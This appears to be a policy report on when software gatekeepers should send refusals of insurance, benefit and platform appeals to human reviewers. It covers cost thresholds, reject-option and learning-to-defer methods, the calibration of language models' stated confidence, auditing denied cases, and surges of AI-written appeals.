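Laws that give people a right to human review mostly require them to ask for it, and contain little guidance on which refusals software should escalate without a request. An institution can decide which ones to escalate by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a refusal is wrongful, *h* the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is, *H* the harm if it stands, and *R* the cost of the review. On average, a review prevents *p* × *h* × *H* of harm, so the gate should escalate the case if

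*p* × *h* × *H* > *R*.

Sending a refusal to a person is worth the cost when *p*, the probability that the refusal is wrongful, exceeds *R* / (*h* × *H*). Here *R* is the cost of a review, *h* is the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers correct when they see them, and *H* is the harm a wrongful refusal does, in dollars. If a review costs $60, a wrongful refusal does $3,000 of harm and reviewers correct 80% of the wrongful refusals they see, the threshold is 60 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 2.5%.

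A refusal that is 97% likely to be right is therefore still worth reviewing. Reviewing 1,000 such refusals would cost $60,000. About 30 would be wrongful, and reviewers would correct 24 of them, preventing $72,000 of harm.

The threshold is lower when more is at stake. With the same reviewers, it would be about 21% for a $350 blood test and 0.25% for a $30,000 rehabilitation stay. An institution that uses the same confidence cut-off for every case will review too many small refusals and too few large ones.

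*H* should include only harm that the review can still prevent. For a patient who has to leave a rehabilitation centre on Friday, *H* drops sharply on Saturday. *H* should also be higher if a correction would expose a fault that affects other people, such as when Meta wrongly added the cartoon to its bank of banned images. The formula leaves out the value people place on being heard, so it gives a minimum amount of review.

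Reviewers also reverse some correct refusals. If they do so with probability *w*, at a cost of *W* each time, the threshold becomes

(*R* + *w* × *W*) / (*h* × *H* + *w* × *W*).

If reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of correct refusals and each wrong reversal costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 4.5%, and the refusal that is 97% likely to be right no longer qualifies for review. Reviewers who make more mistakes can cancel the benefit. At these costs, the staff in the earlier example who corrected 20 mistakes and introduced 60 would prevent $60,000 of harm and cause $60,000 of new losses, and their 1,000 reviews would cost another $60,000.

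### When someone else bears the harm

Institutions rarely bear all the harm of their mistakes. If an institution bears only $300 of the $3,000, its own threshold for sending a case to a person is 60 / (0.8 × 300), or 25%.

If 1,000 refusals each have a 10% chance of being wrongful, reviewing them all would cost $60,000 and correct 80 of the expected 100 wrongful ones, preventing $240,000 of harm. The institution would save only $24,000 of that, so it would lose money on the reviews. WISeR's vendors have even less reason to look for mistakes, since they lose their fee for a refusal if they later approve the request.

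A more accurate model wouldn't remove this conflict, because the institution could estimate every *p* perfectly and still choose the 25% threshold. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) argue in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* that the threshold for fuller review is a governance decision, which needs a named owner and should be recorded in every case it affects. They write about industrial equipment data, but the same practice at an insurer would let a regulator see who chose the 25% threshold.

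### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals a month, with the same costs and reviewers as in the first example.

| Chance that each refusal is wrongful | Refusals | Wrongful refusals | Corrected if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 120 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 96 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 40 |

At a threshold of 2.5%, the agency should review the 5,000 refusals in the first three rows. If its staff have time for only 2,000 reviews, it should review only the first two rows, which raises the threshold to somewhere between 4% and 10%. Staff would then correct 280 refusals, compared with about 83 if they picked 2,000 at random.

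Reviewing the 3,000 refusals in the third row would cost $180,000 and correct 96 of them, or $1,875 per correction. Each wrong refusal left uncorrected does $3,000 of harm, so the agency would do better to hire more reviewers than to leave these cases unreviewed.

Rushing the existing staff through all 5,000 cases would probably be worse than leaving some out. If *h* fell from 80% to 30%, they would correct 141 refusals, about half as many as if they reviewed 2,000 cases properly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is part of recent work on referral systems whose human experts change over time, for example because they tire.

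### Chow's reject rule

The cost comparison resembles a rule that Chow published in 1970 for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining to answer, the system should answer only when one answer has more than a 1 − *c* chance of being right. If *c* is 0.2, that chance must be above 80%.

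When there are enough reviewers, the system only has to estimate whether a refusal's chance of being wrongful is above or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 2.5%, a refusal with a 5% chance and one with a 40% chance both go to a person. When there are too few reviewers, the system also has to distinguish between those two refusals so that it can rank them.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for language models. In this report's notation, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − *R*/*H*, which is 98% for a $60 review and $3,000 of harm. The rule assumes that the human always gets the answer right. If reviewers correct only 80% of wrongful refusals, the cut-off falls to 97.5%.

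They also show that costs rise whether the model consistently overstates or understates its chance of being right. If it overstates that chance by five percentage points, a cut-off of 97.5% works like one of 92.5%. The agency above would then leave all 3,000 refusals in the third row unreviewed, although its policy is to review them.

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that real systems usually don't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. With separate thresholds, a platform whose model is overconfident about hacked accounts could send those appeals to a person more readily than others.

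### Hard cases and cases a person would judge better

A case that is difficult for software may be just as difficult for a person. Suppose one refusal depends on an illegible invoice whose issuer has closed, and another depends on a missing test result that the patient's doctor could read out over the phone. The model might estimate a 40% chance that the first refusal is wrongful and only a 5% chance that the second is. But if both are wrongful, a reviewer might have a 4% chance of correcting the first and a 90% chance of correcting the second. If each case has $3,000 at stake and a review costs $60, the second is worth reviewing because that prevents $135 of harm on average, but the first is not because that prevents only $48.

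A gate that escalates the cases that are hardest for the model could send the wrong cases to a person. Learning to defer is meant to avoid this by also estimating how well the human would do. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's basic rule, which is to hand a case over when the human is more likely than the model to be right.

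The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that developers can train the model first and add the referral rule afterwards, or train both together. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues proposed deferral in 2018 to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and AI. Mozannar and Sontag developed the joint training method in 2020.

In joint training, each example includes the facts of a case, the correct outcome and what a human decided. Training penalises the system for the model's mistakes on cases it keeps and for the human's mistakes on cases it hands over. The model can therefore specialise in cases that people handle badly and leave others to them. But this requires records of human decisions on a wide range of cases, and an existing gate's records contain no human decisions on the appeals it closed.

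Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that routes cases must be calibrated well enough to identify where the human is better than the model. This gets harder as the human becomes more expert, and it becomes impossible when she uses information that the system can't observe. More data of the same kind can't remove this limit. For example, an insurer's system may be unable to distinguish two refusals, even though a call to the doctor would reverse one and confirm the other. Human review is most valuable in this situation, so a person's request for review should carry some weight even when the system gives the case a low score.

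Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that learning to defer has either the human or the model decide each case, when a human could instead contribute information. Their system decides when to ask an expert for input, then passes that input to a second model trained to use it. A caseworker could phone the doctor, add the test result to the file and run the software again. That might correct many refusals with little effort, but it wouldn't count as human review unless the caseworker could also change the decision.

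### Asking a model how confident it is

To apply the 2.5% threshold, a gate has to distinguish refusals that are 97% likely to be right from those that are 98% likely. Asking a language model to state its confidence is the easiest method, but it isn't yet precise enough for this.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.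 These models are no longer the newest, but an institution clearly can't assume that an accurate model also knows when it is wrong.

More recent models still differ widely. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models find facts in invented financial documents, a task somewhat like reading a claims file. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers, all with a stated confidence of 90% or above, and 83% of them were right. A gate that sent only answers below 90% confidence to a person would have let through all 21 mistakes.

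Claude Fable 5 did much better. When it stated a confidence of 90 or above, its confidence averaged 94.5 and it was right 95% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents made it slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 93.5 and 89% of answers right. When it stated a confidence in the 80s, it was right only about 65% of the time in both conditions, but there were just 20 and 26 of these answers. The whole test used 41 questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of how the model had written a date or an amount, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

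Scores that bunch together also make it hard to choose which cases to review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 551 acute medical cases in which a small model gave more than 60% of its diagnoses a confidence of 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted to accept the most confident half of the diagnoses would have to break ties at random. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar findings for other small models, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they were right.

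The way developers train models may be one cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can worsen the model's calibration.

Good calibration on one kind of case may not carry over to another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether four models could detect when they were recommending products that weren't in a catalogue. All four were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to identify which answer a 17-year-old had written, and for five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of correctness. An insurer that tests its model's calibration on back injections would have to test it again before using the model on wound care.

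### Scoring the evidence

Qiu and colleagues had more success when they instead asked whether the evidence was enough to support a diagnosis. Their small model first questioned a simulated patient and ordered tests. They then hid its diagnosis and reasoning and had the same model rate the evidence alone on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". They used the probability the model gave each level to calculate a continuous score with no ties.

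They then accepted the diagnoses in the top-scoring half and sent the rest to clinicians. Only three of the model's 88 misdiagnoses were in the accepted half, so 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right, compared with 84% across all 551 cases. Repeating the whole consultation five times and checking whether the answers agreed worked equally well, but took about five times as much computing.

An error rate of 1.1% would be well below the 2.5% threshold in the first example. Diagnosing a patient differs from refusing a claim, but the method suits claims well because many wrongful refusals involve a missing document. Hiding the first answer also makes the model less likely to rationalize it.

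The accepted diagnoses were much less accurate when evidence was missing or cases were unfamiliar. Among 181 liver-cancer patients with complete records, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. When the researchers removed the scans and left only basic patient details and laboratory tests, accuracy fell to 84.6%. On 274 cases from a wide range of specialties, it was only 55%. The method ranks cases and accepts the top half, so it will accept half of a batch even when every file contains little evidence.

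Repeating the consultation didn't solve either problem. Without the scans, the model often made the same mistake in all five runs, much as separate models can share errors. On the mixed-specialty cases, it often gave five different wrong answers. Larger models raised the share of right answers in the accepted half to 81% and 86%, still below the researchers' 95% target.

Qiu and colleagues therefore propose that a hospital test the system before using it, on 120 to 300 of the hospital's own cases with known diagnoses. If the results don't show with 95% confidence that the accepted diagnoses meet the target, the hospital tries the five-run method. If that fails too, clinicians review every case. In 200 simulated trials on the mixed-specialty cases, the system failed every time, even with the target lowered to 90%. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar cases because it doesn't rely on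 the model to detect cases it can't diagnose reliably.

An agency could do the same with refusals if it has careful reviews of a representative sample to test against. If a file lacks a required document, the agency could also skip the scoring and either ask for the document or send the case to a person.

### Whether models escalate the right cases

A model may not escalate sensibly even if it has an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan applications and content moderation, along with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, so it acted on its own answer even when that answer was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate exceeded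 100%, so the model would escalate more than half of its decisions however accurate they were.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices about escalation rose from 65% to 87%. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%, but its score fell to about 84% without the statement about accuracy, because it made up the missing number. Models can evidently learn to weigh mistakes against escalations, but they need a reliable estimate of *p*.

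Tests of a clinical triage agent provide examples of both over-referral and under-referral. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Sentinel on 500 readings, such as blood pressure and weight, that patients had taken at home. The agent could look up each patient's history before choosing one of four levels of urgency. Three clinicians independently judged each reading, and at least two agreed on 467 of the 500.

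Compared with that majority, Sentinel rated 22.5% of readings too urgent and 8.1% not urgent enough. It identified 23 of 24 emergencies, but only 41% of the readings it rated as emergencies were real ones. These differences may not all be errors, since any two clinicians chose the same level only about 60% of the time. Two doctors re-examined the 17 most serious over-referrals and in the end called none of them unjustified, but they had read Sentinel's reasoning first, which may have swayed them. The researchers work for the company that built Sentinel, and they tested it on past data, so its alerts didn't affect anyone's care.

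A cruder system may sometimes be better at choosing which cases to send to a person. Of the 104 readings that the clinicians thought needed action within a day, Sentinel flagged 92, while a set of fixed cut-offs flagged 102. The fixed cut-offs produced 250 alerts and Sentinel 144, so staff would have to read 106 more alerts to catch ten more of those readings. About 9% of the extra alerts would therefore be useful, well above a 2.5% threshold. If each alert cost $60 to check and each missed patient suffered $3,000 of harm, the cruder system would be worth the extra work, provided that staff kept reading the alerts carefully. Kim and colleagues argue that they wouldn't, because earlier monitoring trials overwhelmed staff with alerts and failed to improve patients' health.

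### Sorting insurance appeals

Insurance decisions are harder for software to predict. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) trained small models to predict whether independent reviewers in New York and California would overturn a denial. The best model was right on 74% of 9,745 test cases. GPT-4o-mini, a general model from 2024, was right on 53%, no better than always guessing that the denial would stand. Newer models would probably do better, but the short case descriptions left out medical records that the reviewers could see.

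About 45% of those denials were overturned in full or in part. With an average *p* that high, nearly every appeal would qualify for review, so a prediction is more useful for deciding which appeals to read first than which to review. Gartner suggests that regulators could require faster reviews of denials that look likely to be overturned, but considers it misuse to use the models as semi-automated appeal reviewers. The models can also classify a description as having too little information, which would be a good reason to ask the patient for more.

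*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulation of an insurer's whole review process. The agents had to check the policy, take the case through nurse and physician reviews, and issue a decision. The best agent completed 41% of these tasks and 28% of all 75 tasks in the benchmark, which also covered other healthcare work. A task counted as complete only if every required step and document passed, so many failures may have been unrelated to escalation. The agents also used models from earlier in 2026.

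*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes software that decides appeals over prior authorization and chooses how much human review each decision gets. The software tests its own conclusion before finishing. If doubts remain or the stakes are high, a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Otherwise, the decision can take effect without approval and joins a queue from which staff check 10%.

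Seck tested the system on 11 hand-picked appeals and counted ten correct decisions, although the case-by-case results list two errors. Both errors went to mandatory review, which is encouraging. Four correct decisions went to a queue where people review only 10% of cases. One of these upheld a denial, so there was a 90% chance that nobody would read it. An insurer that lets only clinicians refuse care couldn't use the system this way.

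Four correct decisions are also weak evidence that the queue is safe. Software that was wrong half the time would get four in a row right about 6% of the time. Seck would need to check about 119 randomly chosen decisions from the queue and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of them are wrong.

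## Keeping the route to a person open, and auditing it

Even with a sensible threshold, the software will wrongly close some appeals with high confidence. The people affected need a way to reach a reviewer that doesn't depend on the software's estimate, and the institution needs to find out how many people this happens to.

### Safeguards that a threshold can't supply

The simplest safeguard is to bar software from refusing a request for a person. Lyons and colleagues quote Marco Almada, who calls an effective way to seek human intervention the "bare minimum" for a system that people can contest. With this safeguard, Jasmine Ault could have had someone check her login records after Meta closed her appeal within minutes. Software could still have answered questions or collected documents while she waited. Several laws now require something similar, but there is little evidence of how many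 wrongful refusals such requests correct, and they help only the people who make them.

A gate also needs to be independent of the first decision, or it will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Using a model from a different company may not be enough. Leading models from different companies often made the same mistakes on benchmark tasks, though researchers have done little testing on real appeals. Letting several models discuss a case may not help either. Seck cites a study of 3,600 medical cases in which groups of AI agents suppressed a correct minority view 24–38% of the time.

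People need a place to add evidence, because a reviewer who rereads an incomplete file will probably reach the same conclusion. Amazon sellers' appeals provide some direct support for this, as a language model did much better once it could ask for missing information. Australian administrative law gives people a chance to respond even earlier. Lyons and colleagues describe it as best practice to warn someone that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before it is made. A benefit agency that asked for a missing payslip before refusing a claim would avoid some appeals.

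A deadline prevents an institution from refusing people by never answering. If the institution misses it, the case should go to a person or the applicant should win by default. Winning by default can work when an insurer is deciding whether to approve a treatment, but not when 50 people have applied for one job. A default is much more useful if it takes effect automatically, unlike Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions, which platforms can ignore. But an automatic default could also reward people for filing weak claims in bulk, so sending late cases to a person is safer where fraud is common.

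Reviewers should see the file before the software's recommendation, so that they form their own view first. The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that this order makes reviewers more independent of the software, but not necessarily more accurate.

An institution that finds a mistake should correct every case that shares it. Meta instead restored posts of the Colombian police cartoon one appeal at a time. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes recording the information the software received for each decision, the relevant circumstances at the time and the software version used. An agency that discovered a fault could then find the other people the fault had affected.

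Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the idea with Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. To check whether the airline had exploited the bankruptcy, an investigator would need to know when the cheaper seats sold out and what each class of seat had cost. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa. The researchers did not test their proposal on a working system, and they acknowledge that keeping such detailed records could conflict with privacy rules. Michigan's review of fraud findings that nobody had appealed is better evidence that correcting cases in bulk works.

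### How American states audit refused claims

An institution can have all six safeguards and still not know how many people its gate wrongly blocks. To find out, it has to review a random sample of blocked cases. Checking only the cases that someone chose to appeal or escalate would bring back the problem of selective labels.

Unemployment insurance in the United States offers a working model for auditing denials. Under a program overseen by the U.S. Department of Labor, each state draws a random sample of denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them. The investigators use the existing file but also conduct new interviews and collect new information (O'Rourke, *Workers Denied*, 2025). The sample includes at least 150 denials a year in each of three categories: too little past income, the reason for leaving a job, and failure to meet other conditions such as looking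 for work.

Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper. O'Rourke wrote the brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, but the figures come from the official audits.

The audits also help locate the cause. In 2023, 35% of Georgia's denials for insufficient income were improper, compared with 11% nationally. Incorrect wage figures accounted for 98% of the errors in those Georgia denials. More careful reviewers working from the same wage records would have achieved little.

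Errors can also be concentrated in a small share of cases. In about 7% of denials for insufficient income nationally, the state had recalculated the claimant's income without applying rules that can count more recent or older wages. More than half of these denials were improper, and those errors made up over a third of all improper denials for insufficient income. A state could prevent many of them by checking the other wages every time.

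The audits don't cover people who gave up before receiving a denial, and investigators check only the original reason for the denial. The samples are also fairly small. A U.S. Department of Labor specimen report for a fictional state shows an improper denial rate of 11.6% based on 128 cases, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

### Auditing a gate

Suppose a gate blocks 20,000 cases in a year. An auditor sends a random sample of 400 for full review, and reviewers find that 20 were wrongly refused. That is 5% of the sample, which implies about 1,000 wrongful refusals among all the blocked cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 8%, or 600 to 1,600 cases. The institution should publish the interval as well as the 5%, because the true number could plausibly be as high as 1,600.

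At $60 a review, the audit would cost $24,000. Making the interval half as wide would require about four times as many reviews.

The estimate also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they recognise only 80% of wrongful refusals, the 20 they found imply 25 in the sample. Reviewers should be able to contact the person or their doctor, because a wrongful refusal can look correct when a document is missing. Mixing in cases the gate passed, without telling reviewers which are which, would stop them from assuming every case deserves a refusal. The institution should reverse the 20 wrongful refusals and look for others with the same causes.

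An overall rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose 40 of the 400 cases come from people who don't write English well, and four of those are wrongful refusals. The group's rate is 10%, but its interval runs from about 4% to 23%, so the difference from the overall rate could be due to chance. The auditor should take a larger sample from that group, then weight each group by its true share of all cases when calculating the overall rate.

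Audits should test separately for the effect of writing style, since a gate may respond to how well someone argues rather than what happened to them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses software to rate features of complaints to banks, such as the severity of the financial loss described, separately from whether the complaint is justified. An auditor could use similar ratings to check whether a gate more often wrongly blocks people who describe their losses briefly.

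Publication lets outsiders check whether an institution is improving. The Labor Department publishes state results, including the causes of improper denials and who was responsible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), by contrast, plans to stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints because it considers them one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Researchers will lose a useful source. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), for example, used 687,241 of these accounts. The bureau's objection is somewhat reasonable for unverified complaints, but it wouldn't apply to audit results, because reviewers have examined the evidence on both sides.

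### Counting the people who give up

An audit of blocked cases leaves out people who gave up while trying to reach a person. Suppose 1,000 people ask a benefit agency for a human review. The agency reviews 700 cases after an average of two days, and the other 300 people give up after two weeks. If the agency measures only completed reviews, it will report an average wait of two days. That average could fall if more people with slow cases gave up.

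A better measure is the share of all 1,000 people who reached someone able to change the decision within a set time, such as a week. The clock should start when a person first asks, so that time spent with a chatbot counts. The choice of starting point can greatly affect the result. Social Security's phone statistics, for example, record no wait for callers who accept the first offer of a callback.

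A chatbot may have answered the questions of some people who leave before reaching a person. The agency could contact a random sample of those who left, ask whether they still want to reach a person, and review the cases of those who do. It could then estimate wrongful refusals among people whom ordinary appeal records leave out.

### Appeals written with AI

These safeguards could bring in more appeals than staff can handle. With AI, writing an appeal takes almost no effort, and articles such as *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourage patients to use it. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) argues that governments have long limited demand through processes that are hard to use, often deliberately so, and that AI removes this barrier.

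There is a lot of evidence that caseloads are rising, but less evidence that AI is the cause. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources attributed at least partly to AI. For example, some German social courts say AI-written claims are the main reason their caseload rose 55% in 2025.

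Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the surges and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues caution that their data can't establish how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of civil cases in American federal courts filed by people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. It had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that a similar measure, the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. A rise after such a stable period is decent evidence that something new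 was encouraging people to sue.

Britain has also seen an increase in applications for judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) counts 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for the year would be 5,260, about 44% more than in 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims.

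*Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to The Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. The article gives AI as only one of several reasons, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

Other causes can produce an even larger surge. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024, and changed its complaint portal in response. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers.

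### Whether the extra appeals succeed

AI may help people file a case without helping them win it. Cohen-Sasson used writing style to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. These complaints cited more legal authorities than other self-written complaints, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among cases with a clear winner, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-flagged cases and 8.4% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear winner.

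The method can't determine whether AI made the complaints worse or encouraged people with weaker cases to file. It also covers only finished cases, and many recent ones were still open. The results may not apply to insurance appeals, which often depend on a missing medical record rather than a legal argument. Cohen-Sasson points out that even in court, more people could win if more file and the win rate stays the same.

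More appeals would also correct some refusals that now stand because nobody challenges them. If AI doubled the 11.5% appeal rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, insurers would receive about 470,000 more appeals a year. Even if only half of those succeeded, compared with 81% of appeals now, about 235,000 more denials would be reversed. Insurers would need more reviewers, but most of the extra work would result from their own denials.

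### Making room for more appeals

Governments had responded to 56% of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. The most common response, in 21 cases, was to introduce AI tools for processing requests. Another 14 cases involved barriers such as fees or limits on access. Barriers are quick to introduce, but they disproportionately deter poorer and less digitally skilled people, and fees do little to shorten very long submissions, such as one of 4,000 pages.

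Hiring more staff keeps the route to a person open without deterring anyone. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service, told MPs that it could see AI tools driving demand in its casework, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, PHSO Ombudsman and Chair on follow-up written evidence* (2026) reports that the Treasury has approved money for more caseworkers to handle a 25% rise in demand.

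The ombudsman had good reason to ask, because it had more than 3,300 cases in its queue. It forecast that, without action, the queue would grow to over 5,500, with waits of more than a year for a caseworker (Beyond the Vote, 2026). It also ranks cases by their value to the public. Beyond the Vote's *The work and performance of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) notes that, as a result, it may accept one complaint and reject an identical one depending on the resources it has at the time.

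The extra staff needed to handle more appeals may cost less than institutions suggest. If an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and the share of refused claimants who appeal rises from 5% to 10%, it receives 10,000 appeals instead of 5,000. If each review takes an hour, three or four more full-time reviewers could handle the increase.

Making fewer mistakes would help far more people. If the agency halved its wrongful refusals, it would spare 5,000 people, most of whom would never have appealed. But if 10% of them would have appealed, the agency would receive only 500 fewer appeals. The drop would be larger if people wrongly refused were more likely to appeal than people rightly refused, but people with weak cases would still file.

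Software could also reverse clear mistakes, such as a refusal for a missing document that has since arrived, without waiting for a reviewer. If a fifth of the 10,000 appeals were like this, the queue would shrink by 2,000. But the agency would need to check documents with their issuers. Schmitz and colleagues list a Brazilian case in which people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

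Limits on repeat filings are reasonable if they apply after a full human review and make an exception for new evidence. They stop one person, or their AI agent, from using up reviewers' time with the same argument. They would do less about a rise in filings that comes mostly from new people. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared earlier in the sample.

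A length limit may be more useful, provided people can still attach their evidence. Ireland's data protection regulator, which has also had a surge in complaints from people using AI, asks for something "short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

A right to human review that software can't deny would come under more pressure if AI agents began automatically requesting review of every refusal. In almost all the surges that Schmitz and colleagues found, people used AI to write text but handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers recommend digital identity checks so that services can enforce per-person limits, which would also stop an agent from filing the same request under many names. An institution could then guarantee one human review of each refusal on request, and use its AI gatekeeper to put the most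 urgent cases first.
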